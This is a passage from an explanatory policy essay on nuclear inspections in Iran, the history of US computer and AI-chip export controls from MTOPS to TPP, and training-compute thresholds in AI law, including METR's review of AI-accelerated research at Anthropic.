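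### Expiry dates, research and undeclared sites

Critics of the deal argued that Iran could wait for its limits to expire. The limit on centrifuge numbers would have ended in January 2026 and the limits on enrichment and stocks in January 2031. President Barack Obama acknowledged in 2015 that breakout time might fall almost to zero by the thirteenth year. Defenders replied that a decade's delay was valuable, that some monitoring would last 20 or 25 years, and that Iran's promise never to seek nuclear weapons had no expiry date. But without the limits, other countries would have no extra warning if Iran broke that promise.

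The research allowed under the deal was a second weakness. Iran could test small numbers of advanced centrifuges and, after eight and a half years, expand the tests. Inspectors could seal surplus machines, but Iran's engineers kept what they had learned. Iran's quick turn to advanced centrifuges after 2019 supports the critics on this point, although Iran had already installed about 1,000 machines of a newer type before the deal.

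The year's warning also applied only to plants the inspectors knew about. A hidden site with 1,000 IR-6s could enrich about as much uranium as all 5,060 IR-1s at Natanz. Iran had built both Natanz and Fordow in secret, and from 2019 IAEA inspectors found traces of uranium at places it had never declared. The agency linked these sites mainly to work before about 2004, and nobody has produced evidence that a secret enrichment plant operated while the deal was in force. The deal made such a plant harder to equip, because inspectors monitored rotor production and uranium supplies. But Iran's failure to explain the traces seriously breached its ordinary safeguards obligations, which the deal had not replaced.

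The deal's defenders have the stronger argument about the withdrawal. In 2018 the strictest limits had almost eight years left to run, and the withdrawal brought forward the short breakout time that critics had feared. Even with the expiry dates, Iran could not legally have held uranium enriched to 60% before 2031. The critics' broader point, that the deal postponed the problem without settling it, is still valid.

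### After the strikes

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement for failing since 2019 to cooperate fully over the undeclared sites. The same day Iran told the agency about another enrichment plant, at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites that day. The United States attacked three of the sites on 22 June. Together, the strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants that the IAEA knew were operating.

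Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA in July, then agreed in Cairo in September to a procedure for resuming inspections. UN sanctions returned later that month. Britain, France and Germany had triggered their return because Iran had not entered direct talks with Washington, restored full inspections or accounted for its uranium (Castanet's *UN watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile*). Iran declared the 2015 deal over in October. Inspectors got into many undamaged sites that autumn, but on 20 November the IAEA's board demanded a fuller accounting and Iran cancelled the Cairo agreement.

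The United States and Israel went to war with Iran again on 28 February 2026. Attackers have hit nuclear facilities in this war too, though the Cyprus Mail's *West presses Iran to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (2026) reports no major strikes on them since 2025. In September the IAEA's board referred Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years, according to the Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* (2026).

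The IAEA's report of 13 November 2026 still puts Iran's stock of highly enriched uranium at 440.9 kg, an estimate for the day the bombing began in 2025. The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* (2026) adds that inspectors also cannot locate 8,599.6 kg of less enriched uranium. Inspectors visited Iranian sites almost daily before the strikes, but in the latest quarter they saw only the Bushehr power station. They do not know exactly where the Isfahan enrichment plant is or whether it contains any uranium (CNA's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026)).

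The IAEA says it cannot rule out that Iran has diverted nuclear material. Tabnak's *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026), which prints a Persian text of the report, stresses that this does not prove Iran has diverted any. Tabnak is an Iranian news site, but the distinction is sound, and governments overlooked it in Iraq. The danger is greater in Iran than it was in Iraq, because inspectors had measured the missing uranium before they lost track of it. If Iran can get to 42 kg of its uranium enriched to 60%, a single group of 174 working IR-6 centrifuges could turn it into material for a bomb in about eight weeks. Destroying thousands of other centrifuges would do little to lengthen that time.

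Iran's reason for refusing inspectors is the trade-off that Coe and Vaynman describe. Iran told member states in November that it had no guarantee that the United States, which sits on the IAEA's board, would not use inspectors' findings to plan more attacks. The US government had also offered up to $20 million for information about the nuclear programme. The agency's director, Rafael Grossi, promised to protect confidential information, but he cannot guarantee that the sites his inspectors visit will not be bombed.

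The United States wants Iran to export its enriched uranium or dilute it. Diluting the uranium from 60% to 3.67% enrichment would raise the enrichment work needed for each bomb about fifteenfold, from 127 to 1,930 separative work units (SWU). Russia offered to take the material, but Iran refused. Mohsen Rezaei, the secretary of Iran's national security council, has said Iran will not send even a particle of it abroad, and the government says it needs the uranium for nuclear-powered ships and submarines (Diario de Pernambuco's *Relatório da AIEA revela preocupação com as instalações nucleares do Irã* (2026)).

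## Export limits based on computer performance, 1991–2026

The UN's list of goods to screen for Iraq had to describe each kind of equipment separately, but for powerful computers the United States and Japan tried to use a single measure. From 1991, they decided whether a computer needed special export safeguards by how many million theoretical operations per second (MTOPS) it could perform. The United States dropped MTOPS in 2006, then returned to performance scores in 2022 to restrict sales of AI chips to China. Both sets of rules denied exports to buyers rather than setting caps that countries had agreed on.

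### From 195 to 190,000 MTOPS

Japanese companies began to compete with American supercomputer makers in the early 1980s, so the United States could no longer control the supply alone. Under a 1984 accord, the two governments jointly controlled exports of a list of the ten or so fastest models. *Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995), a Stanford University study for the US government, reports that manufacturers came to see the unpublished rules as arbitrary. In June 1991 the governments replaced the list with a performance limit of 195 million theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). President George H. W. Bush justified the controls by citing the use of supercomputers in code-breaking, strategic defence and anti-submarine warfare.

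An exporter calculated the score from the hardware alone, without running a program or finding out what the buyer wanted the computer for. The score depended on how many operations the processors could perform each second, the length of the numbers they worked on and, to a lesser extent, the speed of the connections inside the machine. An operation on 64-bit numbers counted as one, and an operation on 32-bit numbers as two-thirds.

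The government then raised the limit seven times. The steps below come from Goodman and colleagues; *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006), a paper for Congress; and reports by Congress's audit office, now called the Government Accountability Office (GAO).

| Date | Limit (MTOPS) | Multiple of previous limit |
|---|---:|---:|
| June 1991 | 195 | – |
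| February 1994 | 1,500 | 7.7 |
| January 1996 | 7,000 | 4.7 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | 1.8 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | 1.6 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 1.4 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 3.0 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 2.2 |

The first two figures are the general thresholds for a supercomputer. In 1996 the United States sorted countries into four tiers. The later figures apply to civilian buyers in the third tier, which included China, Russia, India and Pakistan. Military buyers there faced a lower limit, 2,000 MTOPS in 1996 and 6,500 in 1999, until the government stopped distinguishing between civilian and military buyers in August 2000. Throughout, the United States essentially prohibited sales to the fourth tier, which included Iran and North Korea.

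The limit rose 974-fold in ten and a half years, doubling about every 13 months on average. But it did not change for three and a half years after January 1996, and then rose 27-fold in the next 30 months.

### Between what is available and what is needed

Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart argued that the controls made sense only if some important military problems required powerful computers, hostile countries had the skills to work on those problems, and governments could control the machines.

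From these premises they derived a test for any proposed limit. The limit must be higher than the performance of the fastest computer that a hostile country can build or freely buy, because no government can enforce a lower one. It must also be lower than the performance of the slowest computer that can do an important military job, because a higher limit lets the buyer do the job. If no limit meets both conditions, the policy has failed.

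The Stanford group based the lower bound on how many machines of each type existed, how large they were and how many dealers sold them, allowing up to two years for a new model to spread. For the upper bound, they asked people who did military computing for the smallest machine they could manage with. In mid-1995 the lower bound was 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS. One group of research tasks needed at least about 7,000 MTOPS, and a group of military operations, including battlefield surveillance and defence against anti-ship missiles, needed at least about 10,000.

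That left a narrow usable range. The group expected the lower bound to reach 7,500 by late 1996 or 1997, at which point no control could cover the research tasks. It expected the bound to exceed 16,000 before 2000, well above what the military operations needed too. New applications could reopen the range, but each existing one would eventually drop out of it, because programmers find ways to do the same job with less computing while ordinary computers get faster. Designing the F-22 fighter already took so little computing that restricting supercomputers would not have prevented it.

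The limits adopted in 1996 met this test poorly. The civilian limit of 7,000 was defensible at first, but the government kept it until 1999, long after the forecast lower bound had risen above it. The military limit of 2,000 was below that bound from the start. Goodman and colleagues had recommended a review at least every 12 months.

Separate limits for civilian and military buyers also relied on knowing who the buyer was. GAO (1998) reported that a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory had illegally received 17 American computers. According to McLoughlin and Fergusson, Russia eventually moved 16 IBM machines from the laboratory to a commercial computing centre in the same town. A Hong Kong distributor sold a Sun Microsystems computer to a Chinese military research institute without a licence, and the computer went back to the United States in 1997.

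In a 1998 follow-up study, *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy*, Goodman, Wolcott and Patrick Homer still found the controls viable, though much weaker. They struggled to name applications that were extremely important, within a hostile country's abilities, and dependent on computers that anyone could control.

### Twenty processors in a room

By 2000, engineers were linking ordinary computers into clusters. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) found that people had built clusters of up to about 70,000 MTOPS from readily available parts, when the limit on a single machine was 28,000. The fastest mass-market processor then scored 3,000 to 4,000, so about 20 of them would add up to 70,000. GAO called the control system ineffective, and the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory warned that ignoring clusters created "a false sense of security".

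A cluster was not a full substitute for a supercomputer. Officials at the Los Alamos laboratory told GAO that clusters were harder to run than to build, because without a manufacturer's software the staff had to schedule jobs and move data by hand. In October 2001 a Defense Department analysis concluded that clusters did not provide capabilities comparable to a supercomputer's. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) argued from this finding that raising the limit would give China and Russia machines they had trouble building themselves. This seems to conflict with GAO's conclusion two years earlier, but both can be right, because whether a cluster can replace a supercomputer depends on the task. A problem that splits into independent pieces runs well on a cluster, while one whose parts constantly exchange data may not, and a single score for processing speed could not reflect this difference.

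A 1997 law required the president to justify each increase to Congress by describing foreign supplies, all the military uses of the newly permitted computers, and the effect on national security. The president's August 2000 report covered 22 of 172 known military uses. Of the 172, 47 ran on computers that the change would newly permit, those between the old civilian limit of 20,000 and the new one of 28,000.

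The case for 190,000 MTOPS was even weaker. President George W. Bush's administration told Congress that ten companies would soon sell servers with 32 of Intel's Itanium processors, but GAO found that only one of them, Unisys, was making such a server by May 2002. Computers at or below the new limit could meet 98% of the Defense Department's military computing needs. This left little for the limit to protect, although the share of the most dangerous work those computers could do may have been different. Defense officials said they had chosen the number based on the market and what they thought they could control. The Commerce Department maintained that the review had been thorough.

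Licensing was already permissive. In 2001 the department received 16 applications to export computers of 85,000 MTOPS or more and refused only one. Six of the approved applications were for China. The department also had more than 700 overdue checks on how buyers were using American computers, because the Chinese government decided when inspectors could visit.

### Counting only long numbers

In April 2006 the Commerce Department's export-control office replaced MTOPS with a measure called adjusted peak performance. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) explains that the old score could overstate a cheap machine's scientific power by as much as a factor of two, because ordinary chips had become very good at operations on short numbers for sound and video. The new measure ignored these and counted only calculations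 on numbers of 64 bits or more:

adjusted peak performance = trillions of calculations per second × weight.

The weight was 0.9 for vector processors, which apply one instruction to a whole row of numbers, and 0.3 for other processors. The limit of 0.75 therefore allowed about 0.83 trillion calculations a second on a vector machine and 2.5 trillion on other machines. Officials wanted to keep control of the vector machines that American weapons laboratories valued, but stop restricting systems like the clusters China had already built.

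This was a better proxy for scientific computing at the time, but it left out the calculations modern AI depends on. Neural networks can learn well with short, imprecise numbers. Nvidia's A100 chip, released in 2020, performs 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers and at most 19.5 trillion on 64-bit numbers.

### Chips designed to the limit

In October 2022 the United States restricted exports to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. A chip needed a licence if it had a processing score of at least 4,800 and could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s) or more. The score was the number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers being processed. The A100 met both limits, with a score of 312 × 16 = 4,992 and a data exchange speed of exactly 600 GB/s. The second limit was intended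 to reflect how well a chip would perform in a cluster, because developers train large models on thousands of chips working together.

Nvidia responded with versions for China that had the same processing score but slower links. The H800 scored more than three times the processing limit, but Nvidia could sell it legally because its links ran at 400 GB/s.

| Nvidia chip | Processing score | Link speed (GB/s) | Score per mm² | Memory speed (GB/s) |
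|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 6.0 | 2,000 |
| A800 (for China) | 4,992 | 400 | 6.0 | 2,000 |
| H100 | 15,832 | 900 | 19.4 | 3,350 |
| H800 (for China) | 15,832 | 400 | 19.4 | 3,350 |
| H20 (for China) | 2,368 | 900 | 2.9 | 4,000 |
| H200 | 15,832 | 900 | 19.4 | 4,800 |

In October 2023 the bureau dropped the link limit, so that a score of 4,800, now called total processing performance (TPP), was enough to require a licence. It also began to restrict chips scoring above 1,600 if their performance density, the score divided by the chip's area, was at least 5.92. Otherwise a company could have split a large design into several small chips, each under the limit, and packaged them together. A third of an A100 would score only about 1,660, but its density would still be 6.0, so the new rule would cover it.

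Nvidia then designed the H20. The controls began at 2,400 for a chip of its density, and the H20 scored 2,368. It was poor for training large models, but its memory was faster than the H100's, and the rule did not count memory speed. The faster memory made it well suited to running trained models, which requires reading their parameters from memory over and over. Nvidia had found the input that the regulators were not measuring, much as German shipbuilders did with the guns of the Deutschland.

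### Permission to sell, reluctance to buy

In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule. *White House unveils new curbs on exporting Nvidia AI chips* (The Japan Times, 2025) explains that the rule capped the computing power companies could sell to most countries. The basic allowance per country through 2027 was 790 million TPP (total processing performance), or about 50,000 H100s, but businesses could avoid the national limits by agreeing to security and human rights standards. The rule would have set the first real national caps on AI computing power, though the United States had set them alone. The Trump administration abandoned the rule that May, two days before companies had to comply.

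Policy on China changed direction several times. The administration began requiring licences for the H20 in April 2025, relented in July, and in December agreed to sales of the H200, whose TPP is nearly seven times as high. Under a rule of January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) reviews licence applications case by case for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory speed below 6,500 GB/s. Previously, it presumed that it would refuse such applications. The TPP limit is just above the score of the strongest chip the rule names, AMD's MI325X, at about 20,900.

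Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions for shipping H200 chips to China. A chipmaker can ship China at most half the quantity it ships to American customers for domestic use. An independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips, and the government collects a 25% tariff when they pass through the country. According to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*, officials hoped that controlled sales of an older design would slow China's drive to make its own chips.

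The sales were slow to begin. By May 2026 Washington had approved the sale of 272,000 AI chips to Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and the carmaker BYD, according to congressional data (Eastland and Ford, *US approved AI chip sales for China firms, including Tencent, Alibaba*). In July a Commerce Department official told Congress that exports of the H200 had been "minimal" (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). By then the main obstacle was the Chinese government. In August it approved the first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent, but required the companies to keep most of their allowance outside the mainland (James, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, 2026).

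Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed data-centre products to China in the quarter ending 25 October. At the reported price of about $27,000 per H200, that would buy at most about 89,000 chips. Financial Express also repeats a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland. Those chips would be worth about $16 billion, which is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's $2.4 billion in sales unless most of them are unsold stock. On 17 November Nvidia said it had stopped the licensed shipments, without explaining why (The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*).

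Checking buyers is no easier than it was in the 1990s. The New York Times visited the listed address of one approved buyer, New Matrix, and found an empty building, according to Cybernews' *Nvidia H200 chips approved for Chinese firms linked to sanctioned entities*.

### Renting the chips

Chinese companies that could not buy American AI chips could still rent computing time on them abroad. The 2023 rules required a licence to export chips to Chinese-headquartered companies anywhere in the world, but did not expressly cover a Malaysian or Singaporean data centre that kept the chips and sold their computing power. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) notes that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of American AI chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) now says its 2023 rule prohibited such arrangements all along. This appears to conflict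 with its earlier advice, quoted in WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), that providing computing capacity as a service fell outside the export regulations.

A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 addresses renting directly. With the January rule on the H200, it forms the core of the policy now in force:

- Selling China any AI chip above the 2023 limits requires a licence. The bureau considers the H200 and similar chips case by case and presumes refusal for stronger ones.
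- Supplying chips to a data centre anywhere requires a licence if the supplier knows that it will give companies based in China, or in other countries under US arms embargoes, access to more than 12 million TPP in total. Linked data centres count together.
- Data centres already providing that much have 90 days to obtain a licence.
- Advanced chips for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil need licences, with an exception for American-headquartered companies that meet reporting requirements.

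The rule also formally repeals the AI Diffusion Rule. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), exporters must obtain records of the foreign data centre's checks on its customers, including checks on who owns those customers, and treat a refusal as a warning sign. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) says the licence requirement also covers remote access used to train models for the restricted companies. Regulators are trying to track the use of chips as well as the chips themselves, which depends on honest records from companies that profit from the business.

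### What DeepSeek did

In January 2025, the Chinese AI company DeepSeek released R1, a model whose weights were free to download. R1 roughly matched OpenAI's o1, previewed four months earlier, on tests of mathematics and programming. Many people concluded that AI developers would need far fewer chips than they had thought, and Nvidia lost $589 billion in market value in one day.

Dodge and Hochberg repeat the widely reported claim that R1 cost under $6 million to train. The figure actually belongs to V3, the model from which DeepSeek built R1. The company reported using 2.788 million hours of chip time for V3 and priced it at $2 an hour:

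2,788,000 × $2 ≈ $5.6 million.

This covers the official training run and leaves out the earlier research and experiments.

DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, which Nvidia had designed to comply with the 2022 rule. DeepSeek's engineers worked hard to get around the slow links between the chips. The result shows that good engineering can make up for a restricted input. It also shows that the first restriction was weak, since it left the H800's processing power intact.

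The same numbers give a sense of how tight the new renting rule is. Twelve million TPP is the output of about 758 H100s or H200s. At the H800's processing rate, that many chips would take

2,788,000 / 758 ≈ 3,680 hours,

or five months, to repeat the V3 run. A tenant at the threshold could therefore train a model that was close to the frontier at the end of 2024, though it would fall far behind companies using tens of thousands of newer chips. Several unconnected data centres, each just under the limit, could supply more if the government failed to notice that they served the same customer.

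### Smuggled chips and the size of the gap

There is no reliable count of smuggled chips. In June 2025 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle figure of 140,000. The range is so wide that the middle figure is only a rough guide. Known cases suggest that false paperwork is a common method. In February 2025 Singapore charged three men with misrepresenting to Dell and Supermicro where servers containing restricted Nvidia chips would go. American officials also suspect Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that rents chips to Chinese customers, of diverting chips to China, according to the Associated Press's *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026).

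Smuggling and renting did not close China's gap with the United States in computing power. In early 2025, the United States had about 75% of the total performance of AI supercomputers in a dataset compiled by the research group Epoch AI, and China had about 15%. The dataset covered only a minority of the world's AI supercomputers, and Chinese owners may have been less open about theirs. In January 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months.

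A simple model shows how a shortage of computing power becomes a delay. Suppose that one country has *r* times as much computing power as another, and that the largest training runs in both grow by a factor of *m* each year. The second country reaches any given size of run later by

ln *r* / ln *m* years.

With Epoch's ratio of 5 and fourfold annual growth, the delay is ln 5 / ln 4 ≈ 1.16 years, or 14 months. Doubling the second country's computing power would shorten the delay by six months. The delay stays the same as long as the ratio does, however large both countries' runs become. The controlling country could deny a capability altogether only by stopping the other's computing power from growing.

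The actual lag averaged half what the model predicts. A country's total computing power only roughly indicates the size of its largest training run, and algorithmic progress lets a follower reach the same capability with less computing than the leader used. Followers can also train on the leader's published research and the output of its models. Dodge and Hochberg say DeepSeek almost certainly trained on the output of Western models, but they offer little evidence.

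A lag of months may not matter to ordinary customers. In November 2026 the Republican chairs of two House committees reported that American companies, including Airbnb and DoorDash, were adopting Chinese models with downloadable weights because they were cheap, worked well and were easy to customise. The chairs called this a security risk and wanted to bar the models from federal contract work. Their report shows that the chip controls did not stop China from producing competitive AI products. It is weaker evidence about military uses, where a lead of a few months in a task such as finding software flaws could matter a great deal.

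### A lead or a spur

The behaviour of Chinese companies is good evidence that the controls hurt them. In late 2025 they ordered more than 2 million H200s, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration greenlights Nvidia AI chip exports to China*, even though Nvidia already sold better chips elsewhere. They also rented computing power in other countries and bought chips at smugglers' prices. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company had never been short of money and that its problem was the ban on advanced chips. Without the controls, Chinese developers would almost certainly have had more computing power.

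American companies were ahead before October 2022 and had more money to spend on chips, so the seven-month lag cannot all be credited to the controls. It is unknown how much shorter the American lead would have been without them.

Critics reply that the shortage pushed Chinese engineers to use computing power more efficiently and guaranteed customers for Chinese chipmakers. Tom's Hardware reports that work on Chinese AI chips intensified after 2022, that Huawei's Ascend 910C made significant progress, and that Nvidia lost its entire share of the Chinese market. The efficiency argument is the weaker of the two because DeepSeek published its methods, so American companies could use them on larger clusters, and because every AI developer has reason to save computing power.

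The argument about chipmaking is stronger, since an industry built under restrictions will not disappear if Washington lifts them. China had been subsidising its chipmakers for years before 2022, so the controls sped up an existing policy. Beijing's limits on H200 imports suggest that it now values that industry enough to keep Chinese AI developers short of chips. The restrictions on chipmaking equipment, however, hold the industry back by making advanced chips harder to produce in quantity.

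Dodge and Hochberg prefer denial to any treaty, but even they expect denial only to gain time. They cite estimates that the West's control of the critical inputs has a half-life of five to ten years, and they think ten years is achievable only with much stricter enforcement.

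## Training-compute thresholds in law, 2023–2026

Export controls limit who can buy AI chips. From October 2023, American and European governments also adopted rules for domestic developers that apply once a company uses more than a set amount of computation to train a model. A developer that exceeds this threshold has to report, test or publish, but may continue.

Training compute appealed to lawmakers partly because a developer can estimate it before training begins, whereas nobody can test a model's abilities until it exists. A high threshold also spares small companies, which cannot afford training runs that large. Compute was also a good indicator of capability at the time. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* (October 2024) points out that the leading language models had consistently been those trained with the most compute.

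### Counting the operations

Regulators count training compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. A language model contains billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and learns from text divided into tokens, which are words or parts of words. For every token, each parameter takes part in about two operations when the model makes a prediction and about four more when the training software works out how to adjust it. So

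training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

DeepSeek's V3 used 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for any one token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

DeepSeek reported a cost of $5.6 million for a training run that used a third of the European Union's threshold of 10^25 operations and a thirtieth of California's 10^26. At the same price per operation, training a model at the European threshold would cost about $17 million, and training one at the Californian threshold would cost about $170 million.

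An outsider who knew only how long the chips had run could estimate V3's training compute much less precisely. DeepSeek used 2.788 million chip-hours, and an H800 can perform at most about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, which gives an upper limit of 2 × 10^25 FLOP. The real figure was about a sixth of that, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data. The outsider therefore couldn't tell from chip-hours alone whether V3 had crossed the European threshold. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, notes that American, European and British regulators have all relied on companies' self-reported figures, with no independent technical means of checking them.

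The formula also covers only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. According to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies*, pretraining made up 90–99% of training compute when the EU drafted its law. Developers now do much more training afterwards, using reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, and text written by other models. Regulators often don't count this work.

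### Five rules and their numbers

| Rule | Threshold (FLOP) | Main duties above it | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---:|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 (2023) | 10^26 | Report training, security measures and test results to the government | Revoked in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act (2024) | 10^25 | Notify the European Commission, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents | In force; duties began in August 2025 |
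| US AI Diffusion Rule (January 2025) | 10^26 | Obtain a licence to export the weights of closed models | Abandoned in May 2025, since repealed |
| California's SB 53 (2025) | 10^26 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 15 days | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act (2025) | 10^26 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 72 hours | Takes effect in January 2027 |

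When President Joe Biden signed the 2023 order, outside estimates put the training compute of GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, at about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. The order's general threshold of 10^26 was meant to cover the next generation of models, while the EU's threshold of 10^25 also covered the current one. Biden's order set a lower threshold, 10^23, for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. It also required companies to report any computing cluster capable of more than 10^20 operations a second. At full speed, a cluster of that size could perform 10^26 operations in just under 12 days. Donald Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office.

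Under European law, a model trained with more compute than the threshold is presumed to pose systemic risk. A company can contest the presumption, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold if it has similar capabilities. The Commission can also change the threshold, though Ansari observes that the law contains no formula for adjusting it automatically.

California's first attempt, SB 1047, would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP at a cost of more than $100 million. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 and questioned whether the number of computations was the right basis for regulation. A year later he signed SB 53, which keeps the 10^26 threshold but reserves its heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. New York's law uses the same revenue figure. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups the California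 and New York laws with a newer Illinois law because all three rely on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports.

### The debate in 2024

Supporters and critics of thresholds agreed that compute was an imperfect proxy for danger. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), wanted regulators to use it only as a first filter. Regulators would use compute to identify which models required notification and testing, then use the test results to help determine what safeguards each model needed. Heim and Koessler also expected regulators to update the threshold and add other measures over time.

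Transformer argued that without a compute threshold, regulators would have to demand expensive tests of every new model, including thousands that were plainly harmless, and that startups would suffer most. Other possible measures, such as the number of users, are known only after release.

Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher then at the AI company Cohere, argued against thresholds. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) summarises her argument that the relationship between training compute and risk is not stable, and that more compute does not always mean more risk. Hooker also objected that thresholds ignore improvements made when a model runs. Ansari also describes work by Pistillo and Villalobos, who listed four ways to get frontier capabilities without crossing a threshold: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, enlarging a model, or using more compute to run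 one.

On the evidence available in 2024, supporters of the thresholds had the better argument. The biggest training runs were producing the most capable models, and a developer wrongly caught by the filter lost only some time and money. Hooker's warning that the link between compute and capability would not last was harder to judge until developers had more experience with other ways of improving models.

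### What sixfold progress does to a number

In December 2025 Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined the results of many tests on a single scale, so that they could compare models that had never taken the same test. They estimated that algorithmic progress made training about six times as efficient each year. After three years, a capability that once took 10^26 FLOP would take

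10^26 / 6^3 = 10^26 / 216 ≈ 5 × 10^23 FLOP.

At DeepSeek's price per operation, the cost would fall from $170 million to about $800,000.

The result depends heavily on the rate of progress:

| Efficiency gain per year | FLOP needed after three years | Time for the requirement to fall tenfold |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 3× | 3.7 × 10^24 | 25 months |
| 6× | 4.6 × 10^23 | 15 months |
| 60× | 4.6 × 10^20 | 7 months |

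Threefold is close to what Epoch AI's researchers estimated in 2024. The highest figure comes from a post on the discussion site LessWrong, *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*. One reader objected that the estimate rests mainly on Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, whose developers used enormous amounts of compute to make up for inefficient methods, so later developers could easily do better. The objection is a good reason not to apply the figure to the best models, but the figure might still describe how quickly others can match an inefficient one.

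Even the sixfold rate may overstate what a small developer can do. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many new methods help large training runs more than small ones. In his invented example, a technique makes a run of 10^20 FLOP 1.1 times as efficient and a run of 10^25 FLOP four times as efficient. A developer with 5 × 10^23 FLOP might therefore miss some of the improvement that larger companies measured.

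### Faster progress at Anthropic

In 2026 METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks investigating how much Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was using AI to speed up its own research. METR found that scores on Anthropic's combined index of benchmarks had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR's conclusion that the acceleration "was not due to an acceleration in the scaling of training compute". METR attributed most of the acceleration to researchers' use of AI.

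Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted the public version, removing most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Extracts in the newsletter thezvi describe a full report of about 100 pages, based on internal compute figures, benchmark scores and about 15 interviews. METR therefore had a reasonable basis for ruling out training compute.

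Staff using Anthropic's strongest internal model told METR that they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. This is hard to reconcile with progress that only doubled. In a model by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, the pace of software progress is proportional to

(research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45.

With the same compute, twelve times the labour would make progress 3.9 times as fast. Either the staff overestimated their productivity or something else slowed the company down.

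Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses Greenblatt's equation to question how much of the acceleration came from AI. Researchers need compute to test their ideas as well as to train the finished model. If AI doubles research labour, progress speeds up by only 46%, but doubling research compute as well makes it twice as fast. Tadepalli puts METR's estimate of AI's share at 80% and argues that the true share is below half. This argument assumes that Anthropic expanded its research compute in step with AI's contribution. Anthropic had a strong incentive to do so, but that doesn't show that it did.

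A law that counts the operations in one training run would miss both possible causes, better researchers and more experiments, because neither necessarily makes the final run larger.

### Frontier models below 10^26

On 4 December 2026 Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed that most Claude models released that year had used less than 10^26 FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) is mainly about limits based on how well a model predicts text, but his disclosure was also the strongest evidence so far against the American thresholds. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Kaplan thinks a developer could remain at the frontier without exceeding 10^26 in any single run, even without limiting the speed of its research. He still considers compute perhaps the most important resource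 for AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning all need it.

Sam McCandlish, another co-founder, added that some of the models had used much less than 10^26. He said that outsiders generally overestimate how much compute Anthropic needs, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*. Neither co-founder gave figures for individual models. Anthropic benefits from looking efficient, but there are good reasons to believe the disclosure, since the company was giving rivals useful information and arguing for a rule that would cover more of its own products. The disclosure is weaker evidence about other companies because McCandlish thinks Anthropic trains more efficiently than its competitors.

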